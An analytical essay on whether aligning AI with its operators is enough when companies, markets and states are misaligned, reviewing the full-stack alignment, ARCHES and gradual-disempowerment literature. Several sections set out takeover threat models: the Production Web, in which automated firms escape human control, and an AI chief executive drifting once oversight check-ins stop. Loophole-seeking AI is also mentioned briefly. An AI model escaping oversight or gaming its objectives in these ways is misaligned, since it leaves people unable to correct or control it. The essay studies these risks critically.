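# Full-stack alignment: is it enough to align AI with its operators when institutions are misaligned?

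## The question and the terms it depends on

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to behave as people want them to. Most technical work in the field asks whether a system is trying to do what the person or organisation giving it a task meant. A smaller body of work asks what happens if this succeeds. Companies, armies and governments often pursue goals that hurt other people, and an AI system that faithfully serves them would help them do so. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems and the institutions around them need to be aligned together. Other researchers think that aligning AI with its operators would remove most of the danger, or at least has to come first.

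*Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of a trading bot that obeys the letter of financial regulations while exploiting the spirit of the market's rules. The paper doesn't give details, but suppose an investment firm tells its bot to earn as much as it can without breaking any rule. The bot learns to recognise when a pension fund is buying a large holding in small pieces, buys ahead of the fund, and sells to it at a slightly higher price. The bot does exactly what the firm asked, but the money comes from future pensioners, who have no say in how the bot runs.

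Edelman and colleagues present the trading bot as something "we may see", and the two works they cite for it are catalogues of AI systems that found loopholes in their own objectives. Those cases are a different kind of failure, because the designers are typically unhappy with the result, whereas the trading firm is delighted. So the bot is best read as a thought experiment. It shows that an AI can serve its operator faithfully and still produce bad outcomes, but not how often this happens.

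### Aligned with whom?

The firm in this example is the operator, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. Operator alignment means that the system tries to do what its operator intends. This definition is close to that of alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An AI can be aligned in this sense and still make mistakes, as a loyal human assistant can. Christiano separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right, and notes that this makes his definition much narrower than some others.

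In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano calls the same property "intent alignment", but describes the AI as trying to do what "we" want. The interview's stock example of misalignment is an AI that tries to make paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Who "we" are matters a great deal for the trading bot but hardly matters in this example, because the engineer, the engineer's employer and everyone else all lose.

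"Aligned" has a definite meaning only when we specify what the AI system is aligned with. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define an AI system as aligned with another entity if it behaves in accordance with that entity's values. The entity may be a human, an institution or humanity as a whole. A bot can therefore be aligned with a firm and misaligned with a pension fund at the same time. Edelman and colleagues call such a system "locally aligned".

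An institution is a lasting arrangement that coordinates many people, such as a company, a market, an online platform or a state. Some institutions, such as companies, can be operators because they can instruct a bot. A market has rules and incentives but no intentions, so it can't instruct a bot, though its incentives strongly influence what the companies in it ask their bots to do. Aligning an institution therefore differs from aligning an AI system. People can judge the stock market only by whether its rules tend to produce results they would endorse, because it has no intentions to check.

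The word "operator" can refer to parties who want different things. For example, a bank might deploy a customer-service chatbot built on another company's model. The bank wants to sell a loan, and the customer using the chatbot wants to know whether to take one. Anyone who describes the chatbot as aligned with its operator has to say which party they mean.

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) treat alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. They consider a system misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, which includes favouring the developer over the user, the user over society, or society over the user. A system that favours the user over the developer might fail commercially, but they don't think an ethical evaluation would necessarily count that against it.

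The developer of an AI assistant also has more power over the user than the user has over the developer. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that the developer's choices affect a user's mental health, attention and capacity to make decisions. The user can change the settings, withhold information or leave, but none of this protects them from choices the developer makes for reasons unrelated to their welfare. An assistant that faithfully serves its developer may therefore work against the user's interests.

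### One human or many, one system or many

Once there are several people or several systems, it becomes hard to say what "aligned" should even mean. Should each system serve its own operator, or should the whole collection of systems behave well? Critch and Krueger sidestep this by talking about delegation instead, meaning that humans hand a task to AI systems. They sort cases by the number of human stakeholders, which comes first, and the number of AI systems:

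- Single/single: a traveller asks one assistant program to book a train.
- Single/multi: a taxi company sends out a fleet of driverless cars, each with its own driving system.
- Multi/single: four flatmates share one smart thermostat, and two of them like the flat cold.
- Multi/multi: thousands of commuters follow rival navigation apps, and the apps send them all down the same side street.

The taxi company counts as a single human here. Critch and Krueger allow this when an institution is organised and united enough that it is effectively one person from the AI system's perspective. They leave open the research question of when an institution meets that condition. The classification can also depend on the perspective taken. The trading bot is a single/single case from the firm's perspective, but it is part of a multi/multi case from the perspective of the exchange, where many firms run bots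 against each other.

ARCHES is about human extinction, whereas *Full-Stack Alignment* also counts much less severe outcomes as bad. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger's doubts about single/single work start from a prediction they call the multiplicity thesis. They expect that soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, incentives will bring in more people and more systems. Outsiders will want a share of control over such a consequential system. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, particularly if they never settled the question because they didn't really expect to succeed. The creators can also sell copies for profit, and rival groups that see the system working will try to build their own.

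If that is right, progress on single/single delegation can cause harm as soon as the resulting systems are released. Critch and Krueger describe a breakthrough that leads to several new systems, each serving a different customer. This immediately creates a multi/multi situation, but the designers have never studied how their systems interact. The harm comes from deploying the results before anyone understands the more complicated cases. Critch and Krueger expect the research itself to help with those cases. They also call the alignment problem "the first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society, and think the harder cases are very unlikely to go well unless it is solved. ARCHES therefore doesn't support skipping operator alignment and going straight to institutions.

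Ordinary politics might still manage the interactions without any new technical tools. For this optimistic view, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. They also cite the shared protocols of the internet, which engineers with no formal hierarchy settled by rough consensus. For the pessimistic view, they cite the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind machine guns and mustard gas, and the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to competing investors' use of trading algorithms.

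The flash crash is the closest of these cases to the trading bot, and it doesn't depend on any algorithm having disobeyed the firm that ran it. But a financial crash is far less serious than extinction. The Montreal Protocol addressed a graver threat, but its fourteen-year timescale is very long for software. Critch and Krueger don't claim that these cases are conclusive, and rely instead on a value judgement that it is wise to study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before society urgently needs the answers. That judgement supports preparing, which is a weaker conclusion than that single/single solutions would fail.

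### How faithful systems could still end badly

There are at least three ways for this to happen, and the arguments about institutions differ mainly in which one they lean on.

The simplest case is that the operator wants something harmful. The trading firm is a mild example, and ARCHES gives an extreme one. Even if most developers can easily align powerful systems, someone indifferent to human survival might deploy a lethal one, as might a military or terrorist group hoping to use it as a threat. Making the system more obedient wouldn't help and might make matters worse. The core claim of *Full-Stack Alignment* rests on harmful goals, since its abstract refers to organisations whose aims conflict with those of other institutions and individuals.

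Operators with tolerable goals can also fail to strike a bargain. For example, two AI companies might each have to choose between testing a product carefully and rushing it out. If both test, each earns 3. If one rushes while the other tests, the one that rushes earns 4 and the other earns nothing. If both rush, each earns 1. Each company asks its own faithful AI adviser what to do. Rushing earns more if the rival tests (4 against 3) and also if the rival rushes (1 against 0), so both advisers recommend it, and both companies end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Both advisers gave correct and loyal advice, but the companies lack an agreement that each can trust the other to keep. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether AI makes such agreements easier to reach. Critch's later work, including a scenario called the Production Web in which automated companies gradually escape human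 control, depends mostly on failures of this kind.

The remaining possibility is that institutions stop needing people, and so stop serving them. Edelman and colleagues observe that companies and countries have so far had to look after people reasonably well because they depend on them. If firms consist mainly of AI workers, and states no longer need citizens to pay taxes or fight wars, that pressure weakens. They compare this to states that live off oil revenue, which have often, though not always, neglected their citizens despite great wealth. ARCHES describes a version in which autonomous corporations come to sustain an economy without humans, who then have nothing left to trade for influence. None of this requires malice, and each replacement of a worker may look like a good deal to whoever makes it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, bases its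 main argument on this loss of dependence.

An answer to one of these worries may not address the others. A new regulation might stop the trading bot's tactic, but it wouldn't give a government another reason to care about citizens it no longer taxes. Easy, reliable negotiation between AI systems might solve the two companies' problem, but it would do little for a pension fund that doesn't know anyone is trading against it.

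### The origin of *Full-Stack Alignment*

The paper grew out of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a small nonprofit that took its name in August 2023. Three of the lead authors, Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe and Oliver Klingefjord, work there. Significant parts of the paper came from a workshop on "Thick Models of Choice" at Oxford in March 2025. The group released a position paper and a website in July, and on 31 July the Institute's newsletter published *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, which presented the project as a research programme of more than thirty people. Shorter versions, with Lowe as first author, went to workshops at two machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. The full paper, which lists 33 authors, appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 3 December 2025.

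David Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Iason Gabriel led *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, so these works are not fully independent sources when they agree.

The claim softened between the summer and December. In the ICML version, Lowe, Edelman and colleagues wrote that even perfectly intent-aligned AI "will lead to dangerous outcomes" inside institutions that are misaligned with human flourishing. An undated research plan by the Full Stack Alignment Task Force makes a claim about as strong. The December abstract has the much weaker "can lead to bad outcomes". One good example, such as the trading bot, is enough to support "can", but "will" needs an argument that nothing else, whether law, reputation or a refusal by the AI system itself, would hold the institution back. The December paper covers that only briefly and is mostly about a proposed remedy, "thick models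 of value", which are structured descriptions of what people care about and why.

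## Full-Stack Alignment: aligning AI and institutions through better models of value

The main example in *Full-Stack Alignment* is social media. Someone opens an app hoping to feel closer to friends. The app's recommender system, the software that chooses and orders posts, can't observe closeness, so its designers have it predict clicks, comments and time spent, which they call engagement. Managers follow a coarser number, daily active users. Advertisers count how often people saw an ad, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Edelman and colleagues call this chain a "stack". At each level, people see less of what the user came for, and a feature that keeps a lonely person scrolling until two in the morning looks like a success to everyone except that person. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's version of the example, regulators see only takedown requests and compliance reports.

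Edelman and colleagues give three reasons why nobody corrects this. First, incentives at one level distort the values people hold at another, as in the social media case. Second, people lose the ability to state goals they share. In education, political pressure concentrates on test scores, so voters and parents argue about how to raise them and stop discussing the aim of producing creative or well-rounded citizens. Third, renegotiation is too slow, because elections and regulation take years while the technology changes much faster.

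### Does engagement ranking give people what they want?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the first link in the chain, between what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets picked by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the two sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

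The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological list (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18), even though Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend longer on the site. So for political tweets, engagement seems to be a poor guide to what people say they want. For all tweets together, though, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices (by 0.06), so the problem looks much less severe than the stack suggests.

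Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by what the user had said they wanted to see. The new lists contained less anger and less partisanship. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A real platform might do better because it would have more tweets to choose from. Still, the result suggests that a platform could give each user what they ask for and leave society just as divided. This fits the worry about collective goals better than the worry about distorted information.

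Edelman and colleagues cite this study among their evidence that recommender systems lead to harms such as extreme polarisation. The study measured reactions to single tweets, and doesn't show that the effects last. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Over six months around the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 9,386 people either to the ordinary feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Averaged over all five, the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by roughly 0.6 points a year over the past few decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. Well-being didn't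 improve, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The companies would have lost very little user time by doing this. Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12, while time on X rose by 19. The experiment covered only desktop computers, so a full rollout could have different effects. But if these numbers are roughly right, it's a bit puzzling that the platforms hadn't already made the switch. Perhaps nobody there measures polarisation, or perhaps nobody pays them to reduce it. Better models of value would help only with measuring it.

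### The case against preferences and plain text

Edelman and colleagues put much of the blame on how designers represent what people care about. A preferentist model of value records only a person's ranking of outcomes, or a utility function that scores them, not the reasons behind it. Engagement-based recommender systems rely on such models, as does the common method of training chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers.

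A ranking mixes values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone who puts their career ahead of their relationships might be ambitious or might be giving in to social pressure, and the ranking would be the same either way. Rankings also leave out reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, a system that records only the rankings can't distinguish this dispute from a disagreement about ice cream flavors, so it can't look for an argument that might persuade either side. Edelman and colleagues add that private rankings don't describe customs well. People applaud a performance, for example, because that is how one shows appreciation.

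Economists have tried to fix the first problem, for instance by disregarding choices that people make while addicted. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and that this can't be decided from the rankings. This seems right, but it isn't an argument for their alternative, since anyone who builds a richer model has to make the same kind of judgement. The advantage of their alternative is mostly that it makes the judgement explicit.

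The paper also criticises values-as-text, in which developers write values in ordinary language, as in a prompt or a model's constitution, without committing to any view of what a value is. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts does some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which of these the chatbot should do. Developers can add "but be safe" after something goes wrong, but they can't predict how the addition will interact with the rest of the text. Slogans are a problem too, because "Abolish the Police" might summarise a worked-out position on community safety or might just signal which side someone is on.

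This part of the case is weaker. Edelman and colleagues report no experiment in which a model trained on structured values behaves more consistently than one trained on text, and they grant that language models are remarkably good at interpreting written instructions. Three of them, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, had been more cautious in an earlier paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They considered asking a model to judge its own answers by a vague word like "wise", and commented, "This could work!" They worried that outsiders couldn't then find out what the model's values were, and that it might have absorbed average values rather than the best ones. Those are good reasons to want values that people can inspect, but they don't show that the model would behave badly.

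### What makes a model thick

Edelman and colleagues want a replacement to meet three requirements. It should separate values from tastes, fads and addictions. It should represent norms and goals that people hold together. And it should carry over to situations that nobody had in mind when they stated their values. They call a structured representation that does this a thick model of value, and compare it to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without telling them what to say. They describe four ways to add the structure, and designers can combine them:

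- Limit what a value can be about, or the format people state it in. A model might accept only what someone sees as part of living well. That would rule out "acquiring wealth", which people mostly want for the sake of something else.
- Tie values and norms to practice, so that a rule counts as a norm only if a community actually accepts it.
- Check whether a value holds up from many standpoints. Honesty tends to be useful to different people in different periods, whereas most local preferences aren't.
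- Require each new value to improve on an old one. Someone torn between honesty and tact might arrive at respect for the listener, which explains when each of them should give way.

The link to practice may be the least obvious. Joe Edelman illustrates a co-author's work on this link in a 2025 podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 325*) with the example of a robot visiting a German sauna for the first time. The robot guesses what each visitor is trying to do, then watches for moments when visitors set their own goals aside, as people do when they hold a door. If those moments follow a pattern, the pattern is probably a norm.

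### Moral Graph Elicitation

The thick model with the most evidence comes from Klingefjord and colleagues, who call their method Moral Graph Elicitation. They asked people how a chatbot should respond to difficult messages, such as one from a user who says she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do.

A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 first interviews each participant. Some begin with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The chatbot asks about a time they made a similar choice, or about someone they admire, and what they or that person paid attention to. The answers become a short list. In the abortion case, one list included looking for wiser, more experienced people in the girl's life who could help her get perspective. Another included looking for actions that would affirm her autonomy.

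Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things that a person attends to when choosing, provided the person sees attending to them as part of living well. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a close friend will check that it is open and look for somewhere intimate enough to talk, but only the intimacy reflects a value. Participants who opened with ideological statements were no less likely than the others to say that their final values expressed what they cared about. This suggests that the definition can also suit people whose convictions are rules, such as obedience to scripture.

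Next, participants judge which values are wiser than others. One value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it with something else that matters. GPT-4 writes a short story about a person who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows form the moral graph.

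Klingefjord and colleagues pick the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. PageRank gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a value that scores well. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A and D have each won one comparison, so a simple count would leave them tied. Under PageRank, B passes some of its score to A, and A passes some on to D, so D wins.

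This is meant to give expertise more influence without anyone choosing the experts. In 60 of the abortion interviews, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The value they stated most often was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgements, it rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one case.

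The 500 participants were representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation, and half finished within about 15 minutes. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented by the process. Participants also saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. Edelman and colleagues later merged these results into a statement that 89% found both the process and the output fair, which isn't quite what participants were asked in either question.

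The biggest weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed partly because the stories were persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and say it needs more work. One easy check would be to have GPT-4 also write stories in the opposite direction and count how often people agree with both. Klingefjord and colleagues also expect some questions to be fundamentally about who wins and who loses, which their method can't resolve.

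Participants in this study judged how a chatbot ought to give advice. They had nothing to lose, because the researchers hadn't yet trained a model on the results and no company had committed to following them. The study is decent evidence that Americans with opposing politics can state values and agree on comparisons between them, but it doesn't test whether an institution would act on those values when doing so costs money.

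### Paying for benefit: market intermediaries

Edelman and colleagues propose five uses for thick models. Three involve AI agents: assistants that help users clarify and pursue their values, agents that understand local norms, and negotiators that look for deals good for both sides. The other two involve institutions: democratic regulation that keeps pace with AI, and an economy that preserves meaningful activity for people. The economic proposal is the more concrete of these two, and it would change what companies earn money for.

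The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* (June 2025) argues that companies usually charge for things that are easy to count, such as hours or subscriptions, because measuring whether customers are better off costs too much. Customers can't insist on other terms, since Google, for example, has no reason to manage a billion different contracts worth $20 each. Companies also know more than customers do about how their products affect people, and individual contracts ignore effects on family and neighbours. The paper proposes an AI agent, called a market intermediary, that bargains for many customers at once and pays suppliers according to how much those customers benefit.

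The worked example is car repair. The intermediary interviews drivers and might learn that they care more about a car that lasts than one that looks good. It groups drivers with similar cars and needs, and garages bid for the whole group. Each bid has a floor price and a ceiling price. One garage might offer to take $200 per car if the repair fails within six months and $500 if it holds, while a less confident garage might bid $320 and $380. The intermediary weighs the bids alongside each garage's record, chooses one, checks later how the cars are running, and pays accordingly. It also arranges financing so that the garage doesn't have to wait six months for its money.

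Some industries already work this way. Airlines have maintenance contracts that depend on whether the aircraft can fly on schedule, and some health insurers tie payments to patients' health. These outcomes are fairly easy to measure. The Meaning Alignment Institute is betting that AI can cheaply measure vaguer outcomes, such as whether someone's social life has improved, by interviewing people repeatedly.

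The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to try this with 200 people in the summer of 2025. An intermediary would learn what each person found meaningful in their social life, then direct money to the organisers of suitable events and outings. That August, the institute was still recruiting early testers in its post *Looking for testers for a Social App*. By April 2026, its newsletter listed no post with results, so the main support for the proposal is still the analogy with aircraft and hospitals.

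### Would a firm act on what it knows?

A firm might understand exactly what its users value and still make more money by ignoring it. Joe Edelman has run into this himself. On a RadicalxChange podcast, he recalls advising people at Facebook, Twitter, Apple and Google on how to turn meaning, or "time well spent", into a metric. For a while he thought this would put technology on a better path, but he now calls that theory naive.

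Jim Rutt, host of The Jim Rutt Show, put the objection to Edelman using breakfast cereal as an example. One company adds sugar, children pester their mothers for it, and rival companies have to follow or lose sales. The chief executive gains by selling his stock options when the share price rises. Edelman answered that this counts as a market success only because markets measure what people buy and not what they later regret, such as cavities. He would replace both the consumer market and the investment market with mechanisms that pay for what customers and shareholders care about as people, so that sugar would stop being profitable.

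This is the right kind of answer, because it changes the firm's incentives as well as its information. But it requires far more than a better model of values. Many parents would have to buy cereal through the intermediary while the sugary box is still on the shelf. Most social media users don't pay, so an intermediary would have to collect money from them and outbid the advertisers. The small losses of time that Stray and colleagues measured suggest this might not cost much, at least for feeds that are slightly less divisive.

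The trading bot is a harder case because the pension fund it exploits isn't a customer, so no one would be measuring whether the fund benefits. The Meaning Alignment Institute wants contracts to cover effects on other people, but its example is a concert that a group of friends should all enjoy. A trading firm has no reason to sign a contract that pays it less for hurting the people it makes money from. Taxes or regulation look like a better fit. The proposal describes redistribution as a way to patch bad outcomes, but a reader of the institute's newsletter objected that well-designed redistribution can make harmful activities more expensive and subsidise beneficial ones. Edelman and colleagues themselves mention a higher tax rate for economic activity that works against people.

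Paying for benefit also gives suppliers a reason to inflate the measure. The Meaning Alignment Institute foresees garages bribing customers for false reviews. An app that promises personal growth could inflate its results more subtly, by teaching users to describe their lives in whatever terms score well. Some outcomes also depend heavily on the customer. One reader pointed out that a gym would take on the risk that members don't turn up or train properly, which it can do little about.

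To keep intermediaries honest, the Meaning Alignment Institute suggests audited nonprofits that compete for users and make their assessments transparent. Edelman told The Jim Rutt Show that an intermediary acting for tens of thousands of people could become very powerful, and that others might copy the idea and run it badly. He said his group has several safeguards in mind but doesn't know whether they will work. He also said the group concentrates on cases where both sides can gain, and leaves problems like agents that lie about their owners to the many researchers already working on them. That's sensible for a small group, but it leaves out firms that profit at other people's expense, which are the reason for wanting to align institutions. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", which is truer of the markets they propose than of the interviews.

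## Critch and Gradual Disempowerment: how competition and automation can defeat aligned systems

A company that knows what people value and wants to act on it may still lose too much business to rivals that don't try to. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, built a scenario called the Production Web around this pressure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The scenario ends in human extinction, although nobody in it wants that and no single company or AI system causes it.

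### The Production Web

The story starts with software that analyses a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. The managers soon let it run their staff directly. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads to nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

Mostly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities then start trading with each other because they can close deals faster. With robots and their own engineering software, they become a self-sufficient network. Their remaining workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail needed for an audit. Lawsuits also make little progress, because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers,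 and consumers are doing well.

By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep expanding production and eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries relax these rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries follow or lose importance. A much faster version begins with software agents that broker deals in a new digital currency, and a little over a year later factories are building more factories across the Earth's surface.

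Critch calls what drives these stories a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning a process among many agents that tends to run its course whichever of them carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind. Critch thinks the same may be true of AI. Aligning or shutting down one company's system might achieve little if a rival takes over its role, and it might even be easier to change the conditions under which all the companies compete.

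In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. It works a bit like a thermostat. Whenever a company slows down to keep humans involved, it loses business to one that doesn't, so the economy as a whole continues in the same direction. Such processes can also be good, and Critch endorses a proposal for one, a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

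The variants explain the idea well, but they are weak evidence that the outcome is robust, since Critch wrote all of them and made competition intense in each. One reader who greatly admired Critch's post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation. A water company with a local monopoly, for example, wouldn't have to dismiss its managers just because software is faster.

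### The obedient chief executive

It's also unclear whether the AI systems in the story are doing what the companies' boards want. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training shaped to produce good business results. The disaster might therefore just be ordinary misalignment, which weakens the story as an argument about faithful AI.

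In answering critics, Critch described a more obedient system. A board of directors appoints an AI chief executive and meets with it regularly to correct its course. Then a rival company drops these check-ins and starts closing deals faster, so the board tells its own AI to skip them too. Even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would resume their check-ins, but a board that did so alone would fall behind, and antitrust law may make it hard for them to reach an agreement. Two AI companies face the same problem when each rushes out a product because the other might.

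The operator here is the board, and the AI follows its instructions, but later decisions fit what the directors care about less well. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned", because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation applies only if errors multiply and nobody corrects them. The check-ins were meant to correct them, so dropping the check-ins could matter a lot. But a faithful executive might notice the drift and insist on a meeting. Paul Christiano replies that an executive who drifts this far was misaligned all along.

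Critch expects technology companies to keep working on alignment anyway, since they want their systems to do what they ask, so he thinks an additional researcher would do more good by studying how AI-run companies and countries can bargain, cooperate and govern one another. Edelman and colleagues would put much of this work under full-stack alignment, so their disagreement with Critch is partly about labels. Critch's 2021 post also says that giving individual systems the right preferences is valuable and arguably necessary.

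By 2024, Critch put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction at 50%, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040 (quoted in Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*). He thinks this would happen through the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. The figure is a personal judgement and can't be derived from the Production Web story.

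### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* covers similar ground, but its authors start by asking why economies and governments look after people in the first place. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through explicit actions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
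3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when rich companies lobby for laws that make them richer.
6. If several systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps to the point where they can't keep themselves alive.

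The implicit kind of control is easy to overlook because nobody has to intend it. People can reliably buy coffee, for instance, because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages and customers earn wages too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century.

If AI does most of the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers would have bought. People also have less explicit control, because a strike has little force against an employer who doesn't need the strikers, and an industry that decent people refuse to work in can run on AI. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but direct an ever smaller share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford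 necessities. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay wouldn't be good evidence that workers are safe.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out, because communities that adopt it lose to communities that don't. This limit weakens once AI systems can write and spread ideas among themselves. Teachers and critics can push back deliberately, but they need time to recognise a new danger. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm. It also spread largely because people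 found it fascinating, so it's at best a mild example of culture that spreads without people.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and troops could refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated economy could supply the taxes without them. Autonomous weapons might not refuse orders, and AI surveillance could let the police stop a protest before it starts. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI to draft laws that few people can understand.

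This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. But if every system obeyed its owner, the owners would still be in charge, which sounds more like rule by a few people than the disempowerment of everyone. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI labour may be too fast and complex for any owner to oversee. They also note that English landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that initial wealth isn't enough to keep power, but it doesn't show that humans as a group would lose it, because the entrepreneurs were human.

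### When redistribution moves the problem

Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can buy things again, but they now depend for their living on a state that no longer needs them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy now serves people only if the state does, and the state's own reasons for serving them are weakening. Something similar could happen with culture, since a state that shields its citizens from manipulative AI content also gains power over what they read.

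The paper itself recommends progressive taxes on AI revenue, so this isn't a case against redistribution. Votes might be enough to keep a government responsive even when it doesn't need its citizens' money. The shift is more worrying the more democracy has depended on governments needing taxes. Kulveit and colleagues, like Edelman and colleagues, cite oil states as evidence that this need matters.

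### Does oil money weaken democracy?

Political scientists have argued about this for years. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that most studies compared oil states with countries that differ from them in many ways besides oil. Using data going back to 1800, they mainly compared each country with its own past. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they graphed, only eight became less democratic as their resource income rose. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. They also found no sign of a "resource curse" in statistical models that control for stable differences between countries.

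Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without much oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 worth per person. With the cutoff at $500, the ratio was five to one.

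Andersen and Ross explain that the earlier graphs looked reassuring because they compared each oil state only with its own past. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states democratised much more. In 2017, Lall filled in missing data with statistical estimates and also found a negative effect only after the nationalisations. So the case that oil has slowed democratisation since about 1980 looks fairly strong, although Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause.

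The size of the effect is less clear. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation over time in the scores of oil producers after 1984. They think these models understate the effect by mixing autocracies with democracies. Other studies find that oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

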